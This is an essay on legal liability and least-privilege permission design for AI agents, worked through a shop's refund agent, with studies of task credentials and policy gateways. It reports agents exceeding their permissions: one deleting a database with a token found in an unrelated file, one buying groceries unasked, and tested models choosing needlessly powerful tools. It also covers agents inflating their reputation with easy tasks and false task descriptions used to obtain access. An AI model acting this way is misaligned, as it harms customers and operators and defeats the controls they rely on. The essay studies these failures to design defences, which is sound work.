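Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets runs refund agents for other shops. An attack would cost those shops' customers $4 million but do no direct damage to the start-up. Narrowing the agents' access costs $40,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack from 3% to 1%, which prevents $80,000 of expected losses, so it is worth doing. Strict liability makes the start-up responsible for the whole loss, but it can pay at most $500,000, so its *s* is only 0.125. Narrowing access would therefore save it only 2% of $500,000,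 or $10,000, and it leaves the access wide.

Under strict liability, the start-up would narrow access only if it had more than $2 million to lose. Under negligence, about $1.33 million would be enough, again assuming that a careless firm pays for every loss and a careful firm pays for none. Shavell therefore concluded that the problem is less severe under negligence.

Later work has questioned this ranking. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if precautions cost money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that negligence can be better or worse than strict liability. Shavell assumed for simplicity that precautions do not use up the firm's assets, although he noted that victims cannot collect money already spent on them. Dropping this assumption lowers the start-up's threshold under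 strict liability only from $2 million to $1.98 million, which is still above the threshold under negligence.

The start-up is also unlikely to buy full insurance. With narrow access, a fair premium for $4 million of cover would be $40,000 a year, and $35,000 of that would cover losses beyond what the start-up could pay. Larger companies can create the same problem deliberately, for example by running their agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

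Shavell considers several remedies besides compulsory insurance. The government could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but a $4 million minimum would exclude the start-up even if it were willing to narrow access and pay the $40,000 a year that its customers could then expect to lose. A regulator could order firms to limit agents to one ticket at a time. This would work no matter how little money a firm had, but only if the regulator knew which limits made sense. It also would not stop firms from running too many agents.

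Courts could also hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. Criminal penalties may influence a founder whose company has nothing left to lose, but they are expensive to impose. Since every remedy is imperfect, Shavell suggests a combination would probably work best.

### Showing which agent caused the loss

A rich firm may pay nothing if nobody can prove a case against it. Economists often treated this as the same problem as insolvency, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two because the difference affects which precautions a firm takes. Suppose a limit on how many records the agent can open would cut the loss from an attack from $4 million to $1 million. A start-up gains nothing from the limit if either loss would ruin it. A rich shop that expects to pay a tenth of its customers' losses would save $300,000 per attack.

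When a customer's address leaks from a shop, the customer has to show which agent sent it, who gave that agent access, and that narrower access would have prevented the leak. If the shop uses only one agent, its records may be enough to prove all three. But if the agent worked under an employee's login, the records will show only the employee's name.

Adding more agents makes each point harder to prove. Suppose the shop's refund agent asks a courier's agent about a lost parcel, the courier's agent asks another company's mapping agent, and a stranger ends up with the customer's address. If the refund agent passed on the whole order record when the parcel number was enough, the broad permissions the shop gave it contributed to the leak. If the courier already had the address, those permissions may not have contributed. The customer can't tell which happened, and the three companies may not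 know either.

Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that an agent may choose other companies' agents while it works, so no person approved that combination. The messages between the agents often go unrecorded. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, but she points out that it does not settle which of several companies should pay.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a more extreme case in *How to Count AIs*. A man asks an agent to speed up his home internet, and it makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

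Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log each time one agent passes work to another. The log would record which agent acted, its instructions, its output and the company that built it. She also wants a standard form of identity that links each agent to its developer. These records would help the customer show where her address went. To help her prove that the shop's wide grant of permissions caused the leak, the log would also need to record which permissions the agent held and which company had granted them.

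A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users grant or revoke its permission to act for them, according to CyberScoop. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that a provider would have to keep records that the user could review, and would need the user's specific consent to hand authority to other agents. Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft mainly concerns agents that use online services on a person's behalf, so it might not cover an agent inside the shop's own order system.

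Better records could change the shop's decision. If only one customer in ten can prove her case, narrowing access saves the shop $28,000 a year, less than the $40,000 it costs. If logs raise that to four in ten, narrowing access saves $52,000. But logs cost money, and they create another copy of customers' details that an intruder could steal.

A law could also shift the burden of proof through a *rebuttable presumption*, which a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the agent that assigned the work bears the main responsibility. That developer would have good reason to keep logs, since it would need them to show that someone else was at fault. But the shop would have less reason to narrow its agent's access, because customers could more easily recover damages from the developer.

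A court could influence which permissions the shop grants by presuming that an excess permission caused the loss if the agent used it in the events leading to the loss. The shop would have to prove otherwise. The court would still have to decide which permissions the agent needed, and a blameless shop might have to pay because it could not obtain the courier's records.

Arbel and colleagues propose a larger change, a new kind of company called an *A-corp* that AI agents would run but identifiable people would have to own. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. They argue that its agents would avoid doing harm because damages would use up money they needed for their own goals. The certificate would make defendants much easier to find, but an A-corp with few assets would be as judgment proof as the start-up.

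### Losses too small to claim

In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his online grocery account. Few people would go to court over that amount. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, cites the purchase as an example of harm from AI agents and notes that the same failure could have allowed a much larger one.

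Losses like this can add up. Suppose the shop's refund agent also has unneeded permission to charge customers' saved cards, and it wrongly charges 5,000 people an $8 return fee, for a total of $40,000. If one in a hundred asks for the money back, the shop repays $400 and keeps the rest, so it profits from the mistake. Other customers lose something hard to price, such as the privacy of an order they wanted to keep secret.

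Competition won't necessarily solve this. Shavell describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which ones are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, so without liability all of them take too little care. Similarly, a shop gains no customers by narrowing its agent's access if customers can't see the difference.

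Customers can combine small claims in a class action, although many American consumer contracts forbid this and require each dispute to go to private arbitration. Public authorities can sue instead, but they have limited staff and may ignore a $40,000 loss. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The act could help someone who has no contract with the developer, but suing over an $8 loss would still not be worthwhile.

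Haykel also considers schemes that compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, which could pay small losses quickly. But if every shop contributes the same amount, no shop saves anything by narrowing its agent's access, so contributions would have to depend on what each agent can do. Another option he discusses is giving companies immunity from liability in return for audits and disclosures. Immunity would reduce *s* to zero for any loss it covered, so it could narrow agents' permissions only if the auditor checked those permissions and kept checking after the shop had qualified.

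### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in response to the hacking incidents involving AI agents. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to both operators and developers. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes the tests:

| Party | When it would be liable |
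|---|---|
| Operator | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking |
| Developer | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. Such a suit could protect people whose losses were too small to justify suing themselves, but an order to stop would not compensate them.

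*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal and discussed what would happen if Congress passed it.

A computer program cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so courts would probably examine the operator's state of mind. Hawley's own outline supports that reading, since MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it would be harder to prove against operators than negligence. PocketOS's founder, for example, did not know what his token could do, so he would be hard to call reckless. A developer, however, could be liable for a risk it had never considered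 if it had reason to know about its agent's abilities. Large developers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they would struggle to claim that they had no reason to know.

The bill is about hacking, so it would not affect most excess permissions inside a company's own systems. If the refund agent leaks an address that the shop allowed it to read, it has not broken into anything. The bill would matter more if the agent guessed a password to the courier's system. It would therefore give the shop more reason to keep its agent away from other companies' login pages than to restrict which orders it can open.

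Hawley argues that AI companies would take more care in training their agents if they knew they would be liable for the harm those agents cause. He also objects to executives who say their products may escape control but do not accept responsibility for the damage. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly. The threat of prison could influence executives even if their company could not pay for the damage, or was so rich that damages would hardly affect it.

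Ohm's testimony partly supports the bill. He thinks the requirement of intent limits the existing hacking laws, and a recklessness test would be easier to satisfy. But Roll Call reports that he also said state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could hold companies accountable in civil cases, which makes a new federal law less necessary for those cases.

The main political objection is that new rules would slow American AI companies. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation for that reason, and Republican senators at the September hearing stressed competition with China. The White House preferred a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

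Krishnan also reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. An operator might therefore argue that missing what its agent was doing was not reckless. A prosecutor could reply that an operator that knows it cannot watch an agent should limit what the agent can reach.

### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

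Some legal scholars would place the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Unlike the Hawley–Murphy bill, this approach does not depend on what anyone knew, and it also applies to losses unrelated to hacking.

If the vendor offers a setting that limits the refund agent to one ticket, the shop can usually prevent the loss most easily. It only has to switch the setting on, and it knows better than the vendor when its agent needs a second order.

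If the vendor offers only one refund permission, covering every order, the shop would have to build a narrower control itself, perhaps for $120,000 a year. If the vendor could build that control for $500,000 and share it among 100 shops, it would spend only $5,000 per shop, so it would be much better placed to protect customers' records. But the shop can still cap refunds at $2,000 a day for very little money, so it remains the better party to bear the loss from false refunds, even if the vendor should bear the loss from records exposed in the same attack.

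If vendors were liable only when they offered no narrow permission, a vendor could escape liability by adding one and hiding it in a menu. Railway offered narrower tokens than the one PocketOS used, but admitted that it had not made the choice obvious. A court would have to ask which company could most cheaply have made sure that the customer chose the narrower token, probably Railway in this case. The court would also need to know what each company's precautions would have cost, and Shavell doubts that courts can get this kind of information when they judge levels of activity. Disputes over these costs could make claims slow and expensive.

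Negligence liability may not lead the vendor to develop narrower permissions. Shavell observes that a firm will spend too little on research into safer technology if courts do not treat such research as part of reasonable care. If every vendor sells equally coarse permissions, a court may find that each vendor met the normal standard and that the shop used the best product available. The customers would then bear the loss, and no company would have a legal reason to improve the product.

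Strict liability would give the vendor a reason to build the new control. If it had to pay for all the losses of its 100 shops' customers, the control would save it $8 million a year (100 × 0.02 × $4 million), far more than it costs to build. But a vendor with only $500,000 in assets would have to spend all of that on the control, so it might not build it even if it were liable for every loss.

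## How should an operator decide what to grant?

An operator that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes still has to turn that concern into a list of permissions. It can do so in seven steps:

1. List the operations that the task needs.
2. Rate each operation that the agent can perform by its worst loss, whether anyone can undo it, and who would suffer.
3. Remove the operations that the task does not need.
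4. Cap the amount, data and duration of the rest.
5. Check what the remaining permissions allow in combination.
6. Name the person who answers for the grant.
7. Decide in advance what evidence would widen or withdraw it.

The kitchen shop's refund agent runs under the login of a senior clerk who used to work in accounts, so it starts with all her permissions.

### Listing and rating the operations

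The shop should start from the task, because staff who start from the agent's current permissions will tend to find a reason to keep each one. Listing what all 50 types of complaint require would cost about $20,000. The shop could instead read 100 complaints its clerks have already settled and note what each one required. This would cost $1,000, at six minutes per complaint and $100 an hour.

Suppose that all 100 complaints required the order and a message to the customer. Sixty ended in a refund and 25 in a replacement, eight required the courier's tracking record, and four required a second order. A sample of this size has a 37% chance of missing a need that arises in one complaint in a hundred. The shop can accept this risk because such a complaint will go to a clerk.

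Next, the shop rates what the agent can do now. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), assesses an agent's risk using factors including the range of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and how freely it decides. The shop should also record who would suffer if something went wrong, because it could easily overlook a loss that falls on someone else.

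| What the agent can do now | Worst loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read any order | $4 million, if an intruder copies 20,000 records | No | Customers |
| Refund any order | $1.2 million, a month's sales | Partly | The shop |
| Add notes to any order | The nightly script blocks customers' accounts | Yes, but not the lost trade | Customers |
| Message customers | An injury after bad safety advice | No | Customers |
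| Message colleagues | Needless replacements and goodwill payments | Partly | The shop |
| Change delivery addresses | A thief receives the goods | Only before dispatch | Both |
| Pay suppliers | The balance of the shop's bank account | Rarely | The shop |

### Removing and capping permissions

No complaint in the sample required the agent to change an address or pay a supplier, so the shop gives the agent its own account without either permission. The shop also has its clerks handle complaints that involve a second order. As a result, the agent settles 93% of complaints within a day instead of 97%.

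Some permissions can be replaced with narrower ones. The agent reads a customer's past orders to spot people who claim for a broken kettle every month, and the shop would lose $25,000 a year if the agent stopped. But for this purpose the agent needs only the number of claims the customer made in the past year, which the order system could report without revealing her address or what she bought. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this kind of precise permission, which specifies an operation and the rows of data it applies to.

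The shop then caps total refunds at $2,000 a day. It receives about 20 complaints a day and pays 12 refunds, which total $720 on average, so the cap leaves room for a busy day. A clerk must approve any refund above $200. This happens about once a day, so he has time to look at the order and the photograph. The agent can access each order until its ticket closes, or for seven days if nobody closes it.

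### Why permissions must be judged together

Suppose the shop now lets the agent open tickets, so that it can log complaints that arrive by email. If the agent can open a ticket for any order, it can again read and refund any of the 20,000, because it has access to whichever order is on a ticket. This risk is easy to miss, since a ticket is only a form. The shop should let the email system open the tickets instead.

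The agent's notes can still trigger the nightly script that blocks accounts, and its summaries can trigger the script that makes goodwill payments. The shop can limit the notes to fixed phrases in a field that the blocking script ignores, and require a clerk to approve the payments.

Parisel's theory of *least autonomy* offers a systematic way to look for such combinations among AI agents. It covers agents that approve others' access and agents that gain reach by influencing others.

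The theory starts with a map of the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then its departments, their systems and the individual records. It assigns a distance, which Parisel calls the *compositional blast radius*, to any two actions on different records:

distance = *m* ÷ 2^(2*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both records, counting the whole company as zero, and *m* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. If *m* is 1.75, a refund and a note in the same order system, two levels below the company, are 0.055 apart, while a refund and a supplier payment, which share only the company, are 0.875 apart. Two actions on the same record have a distance of zero.

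One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws an arrow between them when the greatest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold the operator chooses. An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

A company's agents satisfy least autonomy if they meet three conditions:

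- No two actions within any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a limit set by the operator.
- The operator has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents form a dangerous combination. This happens when one can authorise the other's access and either can influence the other, or when influence connects parts of the business that the operator wants to keep separate.

Parisel proves that lowering the threshold never removes a dangerous combination, and neither does adding agents to the group. An operator can therefore start with a high threshold, fix the dangerous combinations it finds, and then lower the threshold to look for more. It also follows that the shop cannot make a dangerous pair safe just by adding a third agent to supervise it. It has to cut the influence between the two or take away one agent's power to authorise the other.

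A threshold that is too high can leave important links off the map. Suppose the shop replaces the clerk who approves large refunds with a second AI agent, which reads the refund agent's summaries. The refund agent can then influence the decision on its own requests, one of the combinations that Parisel wants to catch. But both agents work in the order system, where actions are only 0.055 apart, so the threshold of about 0.219 in his worked example would miss this link. A small company should set the threshold at zero, so that every link appears. With ten agents and 20 permissions each, that requires at most 36,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily.

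The theory has other limits, most of which Parisel acknowledges. It assumes that an agent can obtain every action of the agents it reaches, so it will flag some harmless links. It cannot represent time limits, such as a permission that expires with a ticket. Distance measures how far apart two records sit in the company, not how much harm an action does. Reading an order and deleting it are zero apart, and a $60 refund counts the same as a $60,000 one, so the shop still needs its table of losses. The map covers only agents, so it would omit the warehouse worker who posts whatever the refund agent requests. Parisel demonstrates the theory on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many real problems it would find.

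### Naming the person who answers for the grant

Cloud Security Alliance recommends an explicit owner for every agent. Without one, it warns, nobody knows who should respond when something goes wrong.

The manager of the refund team is the obvious choice to be responsible for the agent's permissions because she knows the work, provided that the shop's owner judges her on losses as well as speed. She also needs the power to suspend the agent immediately without asking the technical staff, and a deputy who can do so when she is away. The record of each permission should include her name and the reason it was granted, so that her successor can tell which ones the agent still needs.

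### Evidence for widening or withdrawing the grant

The shop should decide what evidence would lead it to change the grant before it has a reason to want a particular answer. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 test complaints without a wrong refund. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the shop can be fairly confident that its agent's rate is lower.

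That is enough evidence to raise the approval limit from $200 to $300. About 240 refunds a year fall between those amounts. If the shop stopped checking them, it would lose about $216 a year at an error rate of 0.3%, and it would save a clerk 12 hours a year at three minutes per check.

This is far too little evidence to justify giving the agent access to customers' records. The agent handles 7,200 complaints a year, so if it disclosed the wrong person's details in 0.3% of them, there would be about 22 leaks a year. To be equally confident of less than one leak a year, the shop would need about 21,600 clean complaints, which would take three years to collect. Even then, the record would be little help in predicting how the agent would respond to an intruder, who will not send typical complaints.

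The evidence must also come from work similar to what the shop wants to add. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents more authority as their reputation improves, but warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A thousand correct refunds for $60 kettles are weak support for letting the agent refund a $2,000 oven. Changing the model behind the agent also weakens the old evidence. Spinellis points out that another company's model can change its behaviour without notice, so the shop should repeat the tests regularly as well as after each announced update.

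The shop should withdraw authority from the agent more quickly than it extends it. In the survey that Cloud Security Alliance describes, only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, so the shop should expect to have to withdraw some. It could suspend refunds automatically if the agent tries to refund a card that wasn't used for the order, discloses another customer's details, or reaches the daily cap two days in a row. The agent could still draft replies while clerks issued the refunds.

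The operator also needs to monitor the approval step. The current version of IMDA's framework suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If the clerk has approved 100 refunds in a row, each within three seconds, his approvals are no evidence that the refunds were correct.

The shop has now settled each part of the grant:

| Operation | Limit | Approval | Ends |
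|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | The order on the ticket, plus the number of claims in the past year | None | When the ticket closes, or after seven days |
| Refund an order | That order once, up to the price paid, and $2,000 a day in total | A clerk, above $200 | Same |
| Add a note | Fixed phrases, in a field that the nightly script ignores | None | Same |
| Request a replacement | The broken item, if the shop has not refunded it | A warehouse worker checks the order | Same |
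| Message the customer | Only the customer on the ticket, with safety questions sent to a clerk | None | Same |
| Check a parcel | Its tracking record, read only | None | Same |
| Recommend a goodwill payment | One recommendation for each ticket | A clerk, always | Same |
| Open tickets, change addresses, edit accounts or pay suppliers | Not granted | | |

The daily cap limits an intruder to $6,000 in refunds over three days. If 100 tickets are open during that time, the intruder can also copy 100 customers' records, which would cost those customers $20,000 at $200 each. The wide grant exposed $1.2 million in refunds and $4 million in customer losses. These limits only work if the order system enforces them.

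### What published guidance recommends

Published guidance supports most of these steps. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes IMDA's framework, first published in January 2026, as a best-practice guide. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that the framework recommends both least-privilege access to tools and data and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* adds that approval requests should be easy to understand.

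OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December, with input from more than 100 contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the list builds on the group's earlier warnings about "excessive agency". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces a principle of *least agency*, under which an operator grants an agent only the minimum autonomy.

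These documents use "autonomy" in different ways. IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Parisel's effective autonomy is closer to action-space, but it also includes other agents' actions. An agent that follows a strict script but approves other agents' access would have little autonomy in IMDA's sense and a lot in Parisel's. An operator told to "minimise autonomy" therefore has to check whether the advice concerns the agent's freedom to choose its steps, its permissions, or its influence over other agents.

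The sources also disagree about standing permissions. Tomašev and colleagues would allow them for routine, low-stakes work with reversible results, and grant access only for the immediate task where the stakes are high. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a stricter rule for organisations made up of agents. An agent without a task has access only to a private workspace and some harmless functions. Each task brings temporary access, called a *lease*, which ends when the agent finishes, runs out of time or exceeds its budget. The refund agent could safely keep permission to read the shop's product descriptions between tickets, so Zhu's rule would cause some needless work. For refunds and customers' records, both approaches would limit access to the current task.

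Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to shrink each time one agent passes work to another. If the refund agent asks a second agent to trace a parcel, it should pass on access only to that parcel's tracking record. They add *meta-permissions*, which control what an agent may pass on. The refund agent might be allowed to delegate parcel searches but never refunds.

Narrowing the second agent's permissions limits what it can do directly, but its answer may still influence what the first agent, which handles refunds, does. If the second agent falsely reports that the courier lost the parcel, the refund agent could issue a refund. Parisel therefore treats every communication link between agents as two-way, even when work passes in only one direction. The shop should have the refund agent check the report against the courier's own record before it pays.

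Guidance on agents' identity is less settled. Zhu notes that NIST, the American standards agency, lists identity, authorisation, auditing and proof of who did what as current requirements for AI agents. Giving the refund agent its own account would meet part of the identity requirement, but it would not show which employee had set the task.

No company can enforce least privilege alone. The developer has to offer narrow permissions and block calls that exceed them. The operator has to choose the right permissions for its work, and the cloud company that hosts the agent has to keep it away from other systems. The PocketOS deletion, which depended on Railway's broad token, shows how a gap at one company can defeat precautions at another. IMDA's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, so an operator that follows it cannot leave the choice of permissions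 to its vendor.

### When nobody can list what the task needs

The refund agent repeats one kind of work, so the shop can learn most of what it needs from 100 old complaints. Suppose the shop instead asks an agent to find out why kettle returns have doubled since the spring and to fix what it can. The cause could be in the supplier's emails, the warehouse's packing records or a misleading product page. The shop has three main ways to limit such an agent.

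An operator could split the work among several agents. One might study the returns, another the supplier's emails and a third the product page. IMDA points out that each specialised agent can then have its own tools and permissions. Zhu divides agents into "operators" with narrow leases, reviewers that can approve changes when a case needs them, and supervisors that can see a great deal but change very little.

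This works best when the operator already knows how to divide the problem. If the handle started breaking after the supplier changed a part in February, somebody has to compare the returns with the emails, and an agent that receives both regains much of the access that the split removed. Adding agents also creates more ways for them to influence one another. Three agents have six possible directions of influence, while ten have 90. Zhu cites research in which adding agents sharply worsened step-by-step reasoning and amplified unchecked errors. His own design has been tested only in small prototypes, so its benefits are unproven.

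A second approach is to start with narrow access and widen it on request. The agent begins with the returns data and asks for each further source. If it makes 40 requests and waits half an hour for each, it loses 20 hours. The shop can reduce the delay by deciding in advance which requests need no approval. If 30 of them are for low-risk data such as packing records, the agent waits for only ten, which takes five hours. The shop also gets a list of what the work required, which it can use next time. But the agent writes the reason for each request, and an employee who cannot judge the reason will probably approve the request. The extra access should expire when the task ends, or the agent will accumulate permissions as employees do.

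The shop could also give the agent wide access to an isolated copy of its systems. The agent could rewrite product pages and rearrange the database there without affecting customers, and an employee would decide which changes to apply to the live system. This suits an agent that controls a whole computer and browser. IMDA observes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with them, so a list of approved tools does little to limit it.

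The copy has to be properly isolated, which PocketOS's staging environment was not. A copy of real customer records can also leak, so the shop should replace the names and addresses and block outside connections. A copy also can't contain everything, such as how the supplier will answer a question. The employee has to be able to check the result, too. She can read 12 edits to a product page but can't meaningfully review 4,000 changed database rows.

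For the kettle investigation, the shop should use the isolated copy for the analysis and require the agent to request each change to the live system. Splitting the work makes more sense later, if the investigation becomes a monthly job with parts the shop can name.

### Do narrow grants destroy an agent's value?

An agent is useful partly because it can find a method that nobody specified. A narrow grant may rule that method out, and a manager could reasonably ask why she should pay for an agent that must keep asking permission.

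The objection is weak for the refund agent. Under the narrow grant, 24 more of its 600 monthly complaints take longer than a day, and it settles the rest as quickly as before. The objection is much stronger for the kettle investigation. If the shop had allowed the agent to read only the returns data, it would never have found the supplier's email about the new handle, and the investigation would have been wasted.

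Urgent work can also justify a wider grant, but the operator should estimate how much harm a delay would do. If the shop's website fails at two in the morning and nobody can approve a repair until seven, the shop loses about $820 in profit, based on its yearly sales of $14.4 million and a margin of 10%. That loss is a poor reason to let an agent make unrestricted changes to the live database, though a hospital whose records system failed would have a much better one.

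Spinellis thinks much of the resistance to delegating work to AI is a moral panic, but he would still delegate only tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks. He would keep final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions with people. A $60 refund can be irreversible, but requiring a person to approve each refund would remove most of the agent's benefit. The daily cap and the $200 limit are a reasonable compromise because they keep the total loss small even when the shop cannot recover an individual payment.

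The agent needs wide access to information for the investigation, but not the power to pay anyone or send messages outside the shop. An agent that can read every supplier email and write only to an internal report can still find the faulty handle. If it misunderstands what it reads, an employee can correct the report before anyone acts on it.

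## How can access be limited to the task, and what does it cost?

The shop can keep its refund agent within the limits the shop has chosen by issuing a credential that works for only one task, checking each action against a policy, showing the agent how much power each tool carries, or requiring approval. Each method blocks some useful work and leaves some risk.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

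Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would take the least work. PocketOS did that, and its agent deleted the database anyway. An instruction changes what the agent is likely to try, but the order system will still accept a refund on the wrong order if the agent sends one.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios and found that six often chose needlessly powerful tools. Each scenario offers six simulated tools, any of which can finish the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools fails with a temporary error, though a second call would succeed. These errors make agents more likely to choose a powerful tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios,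 after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

An instruction helps, but not reliably. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios. Without guidance, Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, used a powerful tool at some point in 77.2% of them. Telling it to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool first reduced that to 53.5%. These rates are higher than a shop would normally see, because the test makes every ordinary tool fail once. A smaller Qwen model used a powerful tool in 87.7% of scenarios with these failures, but in only 6.1% without them.

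Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the weaker of two permitted tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's rate of choosing such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

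### Credentials for a single task

A task credential puts the limit in the order system. For the customer with the broken $60 kettle, it works like this:

1. The complaint system opens a ticket that names her order.
2. A program outside the agent, the *credential issuer*, works out which permissions the ticket needs.
3. The issuer gives the agent a credential that can read that order and refund it once, up to $60.
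4. The agent requests the refund, and the order system checks the credential and pays.
5. The credential stops working when the ticket closes, or after seven days.

If the agent tries to refund another order, for example because it misread something or someone tricked it, the order system rejects the request. No working credential exists between tickets, so an intruder can't steal one then.

A fixed rule is enough to choose the refund agent's permissions in step 2, because its tickets require nearly the same permissions on different orders. Choosing permissions is much harder for an agent with varied work. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a program could do it by reading a description of the task.

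The test used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the smallest set of the 15 permissions that it needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model that was given six examples, and with a simple statistical method based on word counts.

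| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% | 33% |
| Lacked at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Had every permission they needed | 79% | 89% | 57% |

No agent attempted the tasks, so the last row is the closest the study comes to measuring how many would be completed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of its grants should be correct, averaged across permissions. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting raised the average share of correct grants to 94.1%, but 27% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed. With only 100 test tasks, chance alone could move the 21% figure by about eight points in either direction.

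Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the agents' access, weighted by risk, compared with agents that hold all 15 permissions all the time. That comparison exaggerates the benefit for a company that already limits access by department, because those limits alone removed 27.9%. Choosing permissions by task removed 78.3% of the remaining access, which is the more relevant result for such a company. But this measure counts removing a needed permission as a gain, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

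A better model might not help much, because a quarter of the unneeded grants were for a single database permission that allowed reading harmless and sensitive records alike. Noyan concludes that companies would gain more from dividing such permissions than from improving the model that chooses among them.

An attacker could also submit a false task description, which Noyan's paper warns will lead the program to grant too much access. All of the paper's test tasks were legitimate. A shop's customers write the complaints, so the issuer should take the order number from the customer's account and ignore any other order mentioned in the complaint.

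A narrow credential also has to be the only one the agent can use. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, so even a perfectly limited credential for its task would not have stopped it. Before relying on task credentials, the shop has to find and cancel the old ones.

### Checking each action against a policy

Some limits don't fit in a credential for one ticket. The shop's $2,000 daily cap, for example, depends on what the agent has already paid on other tickets. A *gateway*, a program between the agent and the order system, can enforce it:

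1. The agent asks to refund $60 on the kettle order.
2. The gateway holds the request and looks up the ticket, the price paid, any earlier refund and the day's total.
3. If the request satisfies every rule, the gateway sends it on, using a credential that the agent never sees.
4. If not, the gateway refuses and gives the reason, and the agent can correct the request or pass the ticket to a clerk.

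Progent, a 2025 research system, applies policies to an agent's tool calls. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it narrows an agent's policy automatically but widens it only with approval, so an agent that has been tricked cannot extend its own access.

The timing of a check affects how much work it blocks. Noyan wrote rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and sending requests to outside websites. The rules were applied in advance to everything a department could do. In three departments, they removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of risk-weighted access but also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions. A gateway that stepped in only when an agent that had already read the database tried to contact a website should have let those 56 through, but Noyan did not test one.

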